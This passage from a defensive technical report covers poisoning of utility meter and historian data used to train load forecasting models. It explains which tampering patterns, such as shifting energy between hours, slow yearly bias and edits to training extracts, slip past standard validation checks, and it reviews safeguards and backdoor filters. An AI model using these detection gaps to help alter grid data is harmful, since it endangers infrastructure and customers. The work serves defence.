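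Detection depends on a true register reading. If the register also advances by an extra 1,800 kWh, for example because someone changed the meter's settings, the gap disappears and the month passes every check in the table. A feeder balance check wouldn't help much with a single customer, because an extra 60 kWh a day averages 2.5 kW, which is 0.05% of the load on a feeder carrying 5,000 kW.

The customer is then the most likely person to notice. At 15 cents per kWh, the bias adds $270 to a monthly bill of $4,500. A factory might question the increase if it has its own meters, but otherwise it might blame the weather or a new machine.

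### Energy moved between hours

Suppose someone moves 60 kWh a day from the factory's afternoon readings to its night readings. The month's average stays the same, so the readings pass the high/low check. The intervals still add up to the register reading, so they pass the sum check as well. Lowering the afternoon peak also makes the day less likely to fail the spike check. No VEE check would catch the change, wherever on the path it happens.

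Research on transmission grids covers a similar attack across locations. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) defines a load redistribution attack as one that moves load among the grid's connection points while the net load stays the same:

$$\sum_i \Delta Z(t,i) = 0$$

Here $\Delta Z(t,i)$ is the false change at point $i$ and time $t$. When an alteration moves energy between hours, the changes sum to zero over time instead of over locations.

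The paper measures how detectable such an attack is by the largest change it makes, as a percentage of the true load. In the poisoning example at the start of this report, the attack removes 0.1 kWh from each of 16 evening intervals at one house, a change of 14% for most of them. If it adds the 1.6 kWh back evenly between midnight and 06:00, each night interval rises from 0.15 kWh to about 0.22 kWh, an increase of 44%. A check that compared each hour with the same hour on earlier days might well catch that increase, but the California rules don't include one.

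If prices vary by the hour, the customer has some reason to notice when recorded usage is moved from one hour to another. If evening electricity costs 20 cents per kWh more than night electricity, moving 1.6 kWh from evening to night lowers the bill by 32 cents a day, or about $10 a month. Few customers would complain about that. A complaint is more likely if the usage is moved the other way, which raises the bill by the same amount.

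### A bias that grows over years

The high/low check compares each month with the same month last year. If last year's readings were already too high, the comparison shows only what someone has added since. The table covers five years at the factory, where real usage stays at 1,000 kWh a day while recorded usage grows by 10% a year.

| Year | Recorded usage (kWh a day) | Change from the year before | Change from year 0 |
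|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | | |
| 1 | 1,100 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1,210 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 1,331 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 1,464 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 1,611 | 10% | 61% |

If recorded usage grows at a rate $g$ per year, after $n$ years it is $(1+g)^n$ times the real usage, but the check still measures only $g$. In this example the year-to-year difference never exceeds 10%, well below the stricter limit of 25%. A check against year 0 would have flagged the data in year 3 with the 25% limit and in year 5 with the 50% limit.

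Updating the baseline every year makes sense because a fixed one would keep flagging customers whose real usage has changed. But the other ways of judging a month also depend on recent history. A slow false increase creates a trend that an employee can use to verify a failed month. It also raises the past year's minimum and maximum, which the agent can use for customers with irregular usage.

The sum check doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't use history. If the false growth is steady, the first month's intervals add up to about 125 kWh more than the register shows, and the limit for that difference is 80 kWh. The check should therefore soon catch a slow bias introduced between the meter and the MDM, if the utility checks whole months and the register readings are correct. The bias is more likely to go undetected if it comes from the meter itself or if someone adds it after VEE.

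Historian tags have no register to check readings against. Suppose a feeder's current peaks at 360 amperes and its tag accepts values up to 600. If someone alters the data so that the recorded peak grows by 10% a year, it reaches 580 amperes in year 5 and first fails the range check in year 6. By then, engineers might have planned a larger cable.

The series alone can't distinguish a slow attack from real growth or a failing sensor. *Stackade Ensemble Learning for Resilient Forecasting* (Bin Kamilin and Yamaguchi, 2025) lists aging sensors and changing user preferences among the causes of "concept drift", meaning that new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The usual remedy is to keep retraining the model so it follows the latest trends, but the model will then also follow a false trend.

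### Changes after VEE and in the extract

A change in the MDM after VEE may still affect a bill or a market settlement, which gives someone a reason to question it. That protection weakens as the data ages. In Australia, the last scheduled settlement revision comes about six months after the energy was used, and about three-quarters of the readings in a model's two-year training set are older than that. Changing one of those readings may have no financial effect unless a customer disputes an old bill.

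The training extract is even further from billing and may have no audit trail if it is an ordinary file. It also takes an attacker the least work to alter. Two years of hourly load for a whole utility come to 17,520 values, so altering 40% of them means changing 7,008 numbers in one file. Getting the same result by changing the meter readings of 1 million customers would take about 7 billion false values.

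### Measured effects on forecasts

Studies of altered load data mostly assume that the attacker can already do this. Two of them show how much a forecast suffers.

In *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, Luo, Hong and Fang (2017) tested four common kinds of forecasting model by multiplying values in the load history by random factors. Support vector regression was the most robust, closely followed by ordinary linear regression, but none of the four gave satisfactory forecasts when the alterations were large. Hong describes the paper as the first in the load forecasting literature to address cybersecurity formally.

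Luo, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, give detailed figures for different shares and sizes of alteration. They used hourly load and temperature data from a 2012 forecasting competition and focused on the combined load of 20 zones. They trained the models on data from 2005 and 2006 and tested them on 2007. They altered randomly chosen hours in the training years only, so the test compared each forecast with the true load. For most experiments, they repeated this 10 times and averaged the results.

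Error here is the mean absolute percentage error, the average size of the forecast's error as a percentage of the actual load. The table compares ordinary linear regression with the paper's own model, which gives less weight to values that look wrong.

| Change to the training data | Average effect on load | Error, ordinary regression | Error, weighted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.22% | 5.38% |
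| 40% of hours cut by 10% | −4% | 6.97% | 6.37% |
| 40% of hours cut by 20% | −8% | 9.90% | 6.88% |
| 40% of hours cut by 60% | −24% | 24.59% | 6.23% |
| 5% of hours raised by 200% on average | +10% | 9.96% | 5.24% |
| All hours changed, by +10% on average | +10% | 8.88% | 8.31% |

Lowering the load by 20% in 40% of the hours nearly doubles the ordinary regression's error. For a utility with an average load of 5,000 MW, the typical error would rise from roughly 260 MW to 495 MW. The same change would lower a customer's recorded usage by about 8%, which would pass the high/low check. A monthly sum check would catch it if someone altered the data between the meter and the MDM and left the register unchanged. Luo and colleagues altered the finished training data, where VEE doesn't apply.

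The last two rows have the same average effect on load, but the weighted model copes only with the few huge values, which it can ignore because they stand out from the rest. When the bias affects every hour, no unaltered majority remains for comparison, and all five models in the study did badly. VEE also flags large spikes but misses modest biases unless they show up against the register reading. Using VEE with the weighted model gives a forecast two checks against spikes but little added protection against a broad bias.

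A very small bias can even improve the measured accuracy of a forecast. When Luo and colleagues changed every hourly value by an average of +2.5%, the ordinary regression's error fell from 5.22% to 5.09%, probably because its forecasts for 2007 had been slightly too low. A utility that monitors only its forecast error would not notice such a bias.

The researchers repeated one of the stronger attacks on New England load data, altering 70% of the hours in 2013 and 2014 and reducing the load by 30% on average. The ordinary regression's error for the whole region in 2015 was then 19.06%. With unaltered data from the same years, it would have been about 3.3%, judging by the results in *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (Song and Wang, 2025). The unaltered load figures come from the metering used to settle the region's wholesale market.

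We can learn little from these experiments about slowly increasing bias and attacks on peak periods, the two kinds of change that VEE is most likely to miss. Luo and colleagues list both among the cases that still need study. A rough calculation is still possible because their ordinary regression has one term for steady growth and a separate term for each hour of the day.

If someone adds a false load that grows steadily from 0 to 20 MW over two years of training data, least squares fits all of it with the growth term. The model extrapolates that growth, so the next year's forecasts are 20 to 30 MW too high, although the false load averaged only 10 MW in the training data. If someone instead moves 400 kW out of every evening hour and into the night, the hourly terms fit the change, and the evening forecasts are 400 kW too low.

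A utility might not measure these errors correctly. Luo and colleagues had true load data for the test year, but if the false pattern continues in a utility's test data, the forecast will match it and appear accurate.

### No published test of VEE against poisoning

No published study appears to have put poisoned readings through a utility's full VEE process and trained a model on the output, so the coverage table is an inference from the rules. Actual coverage could be better because many utilities run stricter or newer checks than California's, or worse because employees may approve flagged data without looking closely.

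*Integrating data intrusion defense strategy in PV power forecasting* describes poisoned training data that degraded a solar forecast despite the use of outlier detection. An outlier filter resembles the spike check in VEE, but VEE also compares intervals with a register and sends doubtful readings to an employee, so it might have caught more.

In other work, researchers assume which alterations would go unnoticed. Agah and colleagues chose their 75% limit because they assumed that grid operators would spot demand values that were zero or double the usual figure, but they ran no check on the altered data. Their attacker also knew the data set and roughly how the models worked, which makes the attack stronger than an outsider's.

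*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (2026) tested a defense against backdoor attacks on models that forecast many time series at once, and one of its data sets covers electricity. The defense protects the forecasting model, so the test doesn't show what VEE would have done with the same data.

A full test would need raw readings with their registers, an MDM with a real utility's settings, and the employees who handle its exceptions. Utilities rarely make any of these available to outsiders, partly to protect customers' privacy. A utility could run the test itself on a copy of its system, but none seems to have published results from doing so.

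### What limits an attacker

Poisoning through meter readings would probably be hard in practice, in large part because money depends on the readings.

If someone raised the readings of 20,000 factories like the one in the example, their bills would go up and some of the owners would probably dispute them. A utility that received hundreds of similar complaints in a month would look for a common cause. Lowering the readings would cause fewer complaints but reduce the utility's revenue.

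Market settlement limits how far someone can alter total metered consumption without being noticed. In the earlier example of unaccounted-for energy, 10,000 MWh entered an area in a day and customers' meters recorded 9,450 MWh. Raising all those readings by 6% would bring them to 10,017 MWh. Anyone settling the market would notice that customers appeared to have used more energy than entered the area, even before losses.

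Small attacks have little effect on aggregated data. A utility with an average load of 5,000 MW supplies 120,000 MWh a day, and the factory's false 60 kWh is 0.00005% of that. To shift the total by 1%, an attacker would have to make the same change at 20,000 such factories, which is close to impossible if they must alter meters one at a time.

Past incidents also suggest that the risk is modest. Bin Kamilin and Yamaguchi write that nobody has yet observed attackers in real life fooling a model with specially crafted noise. They refer to changes in a model's inputs, not its training data, but the modest estimate is also supported by the documented cases of meter tampering, which concern bills rather than forecasts. This evidence is weaker for data historians, because their audit trails may be switched off and tampering could go unrecorded.

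These limits are most effective against large changes to recent billing data. They do little to stop someone from moving recorded energy between hours under a flat tariff, and they don't apply to the training extract because it isn't used for billing. An intruder at the head-end or in the MDM also doesn't have to alter data one meter at a time, because a single user account there may have access to every meter's data.

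Aggregation also protects less when a forecast covers a small area. *Leveraging Meter Load Data to Build a Bottom-up Spatial Load Forecasting* (Carlier, 2026) describes forecasts built from meter data that map the most vulnerable parts of a network one, five and ten years ahead, so utilities can plan where to invest. If a forecast covers one transformer with 10 similar homes, a 20% bias at one home shifts the total by 2%.

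## Added safeguards for records used in training

VEE doesn't flag energy that someone moves between hours, and no standard check covers the training extract. Digital signatures and hashes can expose changes to recorded readings or to the extract, but they can't show that the original readings were correct. A utility still needs independent measurements to check that, and it can also use a model that tolerates some false data.

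### Signed readings

A digital signature uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The meter calculates the signature from the reading, the time, its own identity and a private key that it never shares. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create one. If someone later changes the reading from 0.70 kWh to 0.60 kWh, the signature no longer matches.

In Germany, a household's meters send their readings to a smart meter gateway, a separate device that stores and processes them according to the customer's tariff. *Das Smart-Meter-Gateway*, a brochure from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), explains that the gateway must encrypt all connections and trust only known devices. An annex to BSI's *Technical Guideline TR-03109-1* sets the format for encrypting and signing the data. Because the gateway signs the readings, the signature doesn't protect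 them on the short link from the meter. That link relies on encryption.

German customers can also view the readings in their gateway and check tariff bills with standalone software, described in Initiative Bundesdisplay's *TRuDI Handbuch*. An investigator could compare these readings with the utility's copy.

A valid signature proves that a device with the right key signed the value and that nobody has changed it since. In the poisoning example at the start of this report, someone lowers 16 evening intervals and raises 24 night ones. If they did this at the head-end, all 40 signatures would fail. The signatures would also fail if they did it in the MDM or the training extract, provided the utility keeps the signatures with the readings.

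Estimates need separate treatment because no meter measured them, so they have no meter signature. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises it sign the revision. Feeder totals have no meter signature either, so an analyst has to check the individual readings before adding them.

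If a customer wires around the meter, the meter still produces a valid signature for a reading that is too low. An intruder who loads false firmware or steals the meter's private key can sign a reading of any value.

The storage that signatures need depends on how much data each one covers. A common type of signature takes 64 bytes. With 1 million meters, signing every 15-minute reading adds about 6.1 gigabytes (GB) a day. Signing each meter's whole day at once adds only 64 megabytes (MB), but an analyst then needs all 96 values to check one. The NSA recommends signatures that a future quantum computer couldn't forge, and these are larger. The smallest version of one US standard, ML-DSA, takes 2,420 bytes, which raises the daily totals to 232 GB and 2.4 GB.

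The devices probably cost more than the storage. Older meters may need new hardware to hold a key securely, and certification adds work. One German gateway needed a new certificate in 2025 because its maker had moved some development computers and changed the delivery method, according to sec-certs, a database of security certificates.

### Hash-chained logs

A hash function turns a record into a short code that almost certainly changes if the record does. In a hash chain, each code also depends on the one before it, so changing an old record affects every later code.

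The following example uses a toy hash function on four feeder readings from the historian. It multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the new reading and keeps the last three digits:

$$h_i = (31\,h_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 1000$$

| Minute | Reading (A) | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 31 × 0 + 360 = 360 | 360 |
| 4 | 372 | 31 × 360 + 372 = 11,532 | 532 |
| 5 | 398 | 31 × 532 + 398 = 16,890 | 890 |
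| 6 | 380 | 31 × 890 + 380 = 27,970 | 970 |

The utility copies the last hash, 970, to a system that the historian's administrators can't change. A month later, someone edits 398 to 376. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 868 at minute 5, but the log has 890. If the editor has also replaced 890 with 868, the mismatch moves to minute 6, where the auditor gets 288 instead of 970. If the editor recalculates the whole chain, the hashes in the log will be consistent, but the last one will be 288, which doesn't match the outside copy of 970.

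The toy function is easy to defeat because changing the last reading from 380 to 62 brings the final hash back to 970. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find a false record with the same hash.

The chain would expose this edit even if the historian's audit trail was off, though it wouldn't show who made it. The utility also has to copy the latest hash often, because copying it only once a day gives an intruder up to a day to change a value and rebuild the chain unnoticed.

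The utility can still make corrections, but it adds them as new entries instead of overwriting old ones. NSA recommends this kind of append-only, signed database where feasible, but recognizes that organizations may need to delete old material. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, NSA advises stopping the training and auditing the whole database.

For the historian described earlier, which receives 43.2 million values a day, storing a 32-byte hash for each value would take about 1.4 GB a day. One hash per tag per hour would take less than 4 MB a day, but a mismatch would only narrow the search to an hour of that tag's values. The chain can cover only values that the historian keeps, so it has to start after compression. The hashes would not reveal readings that were already wrong when they entered the chain, such as those from a relay with the wrong ratio.

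### Dated training snapshots

A snapshot is a read-only copy of the exact extract used to train a model, stored with its date, the query that produced it and a hash of the file. If the hash still matches when training starts, nobody has changed the file since the utility calculated the hash. This protects alteration point 6, but only if the hash is stored somewhere the person preparing the file can't edit.

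Snapshots also help after an incident. In the earlier example of an intruder who used an employee's account in mid-July, the utility could tell from the dates that only the August extract could contain the changes. It could then check that extract for the affected readings and retrain only one of the three models.

Two years of hourly load for a whole utility is a tiny file, so keeping every version takes almost no storage. Two years of 15-minute readings from 1 million meters is about 70 billion numbers, or 560 GB at 8 bytes each before compression. A utility could instead store the query and the hash, then rebuild the extract from the MDM's version history when needed. The rebuilt file must have the same row order, number format and rounding as the original, because any difference changes the hash even if the readings are identical.

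A single hash for the file shows that something changed but not where. A separate hash for each feeder in each month would narrow the search. For 200 feeders and 24 months, that is 4,800 hashes, or about 150 kilobytes.

### Raw values, flags and version dates

The extract should contain more than the meter, the time and the energy used. Useful additions are the raw reading, the quality flag, the estimation method, the date of the value's current version and the user account that last changed it. For the interval that an employee wrongly scaled on July 15, the extract would show a raw reading of 1.00 kWh, a final value of 1.50 kWh and the quality flag "adjusted".

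An analyst can train the forecasting model twice, once on the edited values and once on the raw ones. If the two forecasts for the evening peak differ by 3%, the edits are worth reviewing. If a raw reading is missing, the analyst can leave that interval out of both training sets.

If the extract includes register readings and the feeder meter's hourly totals, the modeling team can repeat the sum and balance checks. For historian data, the equivalent safeguard is keeping the archived points with their original time stamps and flags, and recording the compression settings and query method.

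These columns might triple the size of the extract, and account names may need protection as personal data. The columns are also useful only if their labels are accurate. NSA warns that someone could alter the metadata, and it cites a definition of content credentials according to which such metadata alone can't show whether content is "true". A reading that was already false when it left the meter would still have a matching raw value and a "valid" flag.

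### Comparing a new extract with an old one

When a utility retrains a model, much of the new data extract covers the same period as the old one. The values for that period should be identical in both extracts unless a late reading arrived or somebody corrected a value, and either change should have left a record.

Suppose two extracts share 30 days of 15-minute readings from 1,000 homes, or 2.88 million values. If 4,000 values differ and the MDM's records account for 3,900 of them, an employee has 100 left to investigate. The comparison is most useful for old data. In Australia, few readings should change after the second settlement revision at about six months, so a batch of changes to year-old readings would stand out.

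The analyst should also add up the changes by hour of the day. If someone moved 1.6 kWh from evening to night in each of the 1,000 homes, the net change would be zero, but the hourly figures would show 1,600 kWh less in the evening and 1,600 kWh more at night.

Old snapshots also provide a fixed baseline for detecting slow changes. In the factory example, comparing year 3 with year 0 would reveal the 33% rise that the yearly checks missed. The comparison doesn't show whether the increase is real, and it would flag every business that had grown.

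Comparing the two extracts detects changes to history, but not false readings that arrive as new data, because values that were already false in the first extract will be the same in the second.

### Separate roles and edit rates

If the same account can edit meter data, build the extract and replace its stored hash, an intruder needs only one password to defeat most of these measures. It is safer to let billing staff edit the MDM, give modelers read-only access, and put a third group in charge of the hashes. A small utility may not have enough employees for this, but it could ask an outside auditor to hold the hashes. Separate roles don't help if one administrator or vendor controls all the systems.

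Utilities can also count the edits made by each user account. An employee might normally make about 40 interval edits a day. An intruder who shifted recorded energy between intervals for 1,000 homes, altering 40 intervals in each, would make 40,000 edits for one day of data. Even a crude limit would catch that, unless the intruder used a service account that routinely writes millions of values.

The number of edits alone can mislead. Repairing a failed collector may require thousands of legitimate edits, while a single edit that lowers a tag's upper range limit in a historian can change years of data. Tracking the size of the changes and their effect on each hour's total also helps. All of these measures require an audit trail that is switched on and records the right events.

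### Robust regression

If false values still reach the model, robust regression can reduce their influence. Ordinary least squares minimizes the squared gaps between recorded and fitted load, so a few very large errors can pull the whole fit toward them. Song and Wang propose a method called SARM, which estimates a possible alteration for each hour while it fits the model:

$$y_i = x_i^T w + e_i + z_i$$

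Here $y_i$ is the recorded load, $x_i^T w$ is the model's fit from the temperature, the hour and other inputs, $e_i$ is ordinary noise and $z_i$ is the alteration. If $r_i = y_i - x_i^T w$ is the gap between the recorded load and the fit, SARM minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (r_i - z_i)^2 + \delta \sum_i \frac{|z_i|}{|r_i|}$$

Each fraction in the second sum is zero for an hour that SARM treats as unaltered and close to 1 for an hour with a large alteration. The sum therefore roughly counts the altered hours, regardless of the size of the changes. The setting $\delta$ determines how large a gap must be before SARM treats it as suspicious.

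The algorithm fits the model, estimates the alterations, adjusts the load values and repeats. The estimated alteration $z_i$ depends on $r_i$, the gap between the recorded load and the fit. If the gap is no larger than $\sqrt{\delta}$ in either direction, $z_i$ is zero. Otherwise, $z_i = r_i - \delta/r_i$. For example, if the fit for an hour is 5,000 MW and $\sqrt{\delta}$ is 100 MW, the algorithm estimates no alteration for any recorded load from 4,900 to 5,100 MW.

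| Recorded load (MW) | Gap from the fit (MW) | Estimated alteration (MW) | Adjusted load (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,920 | −80 | 0 | 4,920 |
| 4,800 | −200 | −150 | 4,950 |
| 4,000 | −1,000 | −990 | 4,990 |

Some older methods delete suspicious hours. If false data has distorted the first fit, they may delete correct values and never recover. SARM keeps every hour, so a correct value that looked wrong at first can regain its influence later. Another term in the algorithm further reduces the influence of large gaps.

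Song and Wang tested a two-stage version of SARM on the New England load data from the previous section. It first fits a smaller set of combined inputs, then uses all 285. They altered up to 80% of the load values in the training years, at randomly chosen hours, and found that its forecasts were substantially more robust than those from ordinary regression. With unaltered data, the two methods were about equally accurate.

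Song and Wang plot the errors under attack but don't state what share of the data must be corrupted for the method to fail. In their simulations, the method withstood a smaller share as the number of inputs rose. The limit probably also depends on the kind of attack. When the false changes vary randomly in size, the correct values can remain the largest consistent group even if they are a minority. If someone lowered the values for 60% of the hours by exactly 20%, the false values would be the larger consistent group.

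SARM can miss small changes whatever share of the records is altered. In their simulations, Song and Wang set $\delta$ to six times the variance of the noise, so SARM ignores gaps of up to about 2.4 standard deviations. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 4% of load, this limit is almost 10% of load, and SARM would usually leave a 5% cut uncorrected. The simulations also assume that the noise level is known, but a utility would have to estimate it from data that might be false.

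If energy were moved out of every evening in the records, the change would be even harder to find, because the model's hourly terms would absorb it and leave no large gaps. SARM also assumes that its inputs are correct, so it doesn't address false temperature data.

An attacker can choose which hours to alter instead of picking them at random. *A Bayesian Robust Regression Method for Corrupted Data Reconstruction* (2022) explains that regression is more likely to become unstable if someone corrupts "high leverage" points, which have unusual inputs and a strong influence on the fit. The hottest hours of the year might be such points. Several robust methods in that paper performed well against this attack in simulations, but Song and Wang's load test didn't include it. Utilities should review the hours that SARM adjusts most, because a true record peak can look like an alteration.

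### A filter for hidden triggers

*The Target Betrays the Trigger* tests SAFETIME, a filter that a utility could run before training to look for backdoors. To train a model to forecast low load for the next few hours whenever its input contains a small dip, an attacker has to plant several examples of the dip followed by falsely low load. SAFETIME searches for these repeated false outcomes, not for the dip.

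One method compares unusual movements in each series with data from the same time on other days, and looks for similar movements in other series. When it finds a suspicious series, it uses the unsuspicious ones to estimate replacements for all the values in that series that the model would learn to predict. It doesn't need a clean data set for comparison.

In one test, 30% of 321 electricity series were attacked. Without a defense, 85.4% of forecasts made after a trigger were closer to the attacker's target than to the truth. SAFETIME reduced this to 2.3%, slightly below the 2.8% that occurred by chance without a trigger. Its filtering took about 13 minutes on one processor core. A simple outlier filter had almost no effect on attack success across the data sets where it could run, which suggests that a spike check wouldn't stop this kind of attack.

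SAFETIME assumes that the attacker alters only some of the series, so it is better suited to a model of many customers or feeders than to one trained on a single utility-wide total. It can also miss an isolated target. In one test, an attacker who knew the method gave up 95 of 96 altered electricity series and kept a working backdoor in the last one.

The main experiments cover hidden triggers, not a steady bias. SAFETIME would probably miss a change that moved recorded energy from evening to night every day, because its reference is the same hours on other days, which would contain the same false pattern.

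### Official guidance in 2025

CISA encouraged owners of critical infrastructure to review the NSA's voluntary guidance when it came out in May 2025 (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). Besides signatures and append-only records, the guidance recommends tracking where data came from, checking hashes, restricting access, and filtering out anomalies before every training run. It also advises organizations to consider requiring outside data suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. A utility could require this of its weather data supplier, though the certificate wouldn't cover tampering that the supplier hadn't discovered.

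Some of the advice fits load data poorly. NSA suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones an attack. That may be a reasonable way to prioritize alarms, but it would give low priority to a false load that grows by 10% a year. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, warns that skilled attackers can coordinate their changes so that historical patterns show no notable variation.

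In December 2025, CISA and agencies from six countries besides the US published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance for the systems that control physical equipment. It lists historian data as an input for models that predict when equipment needs maintenance. Under the guidance, owners should know where their training data is stored, control who can view or modify it, and understand how AI vendors use it, especially through remote or cloud access. They should also work with model developers on a data integrity program that covers AI, and protect the data from deliberate and accidental poisoning.

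The guidance favors sending data out of the control network over giving an AI system permanent access to that network. This matches the layered historian design described earlier and makes it harder for an intruder in the modeling environment to reach the original measurements. The copy outside the control network still needs its own hashes and access limits.
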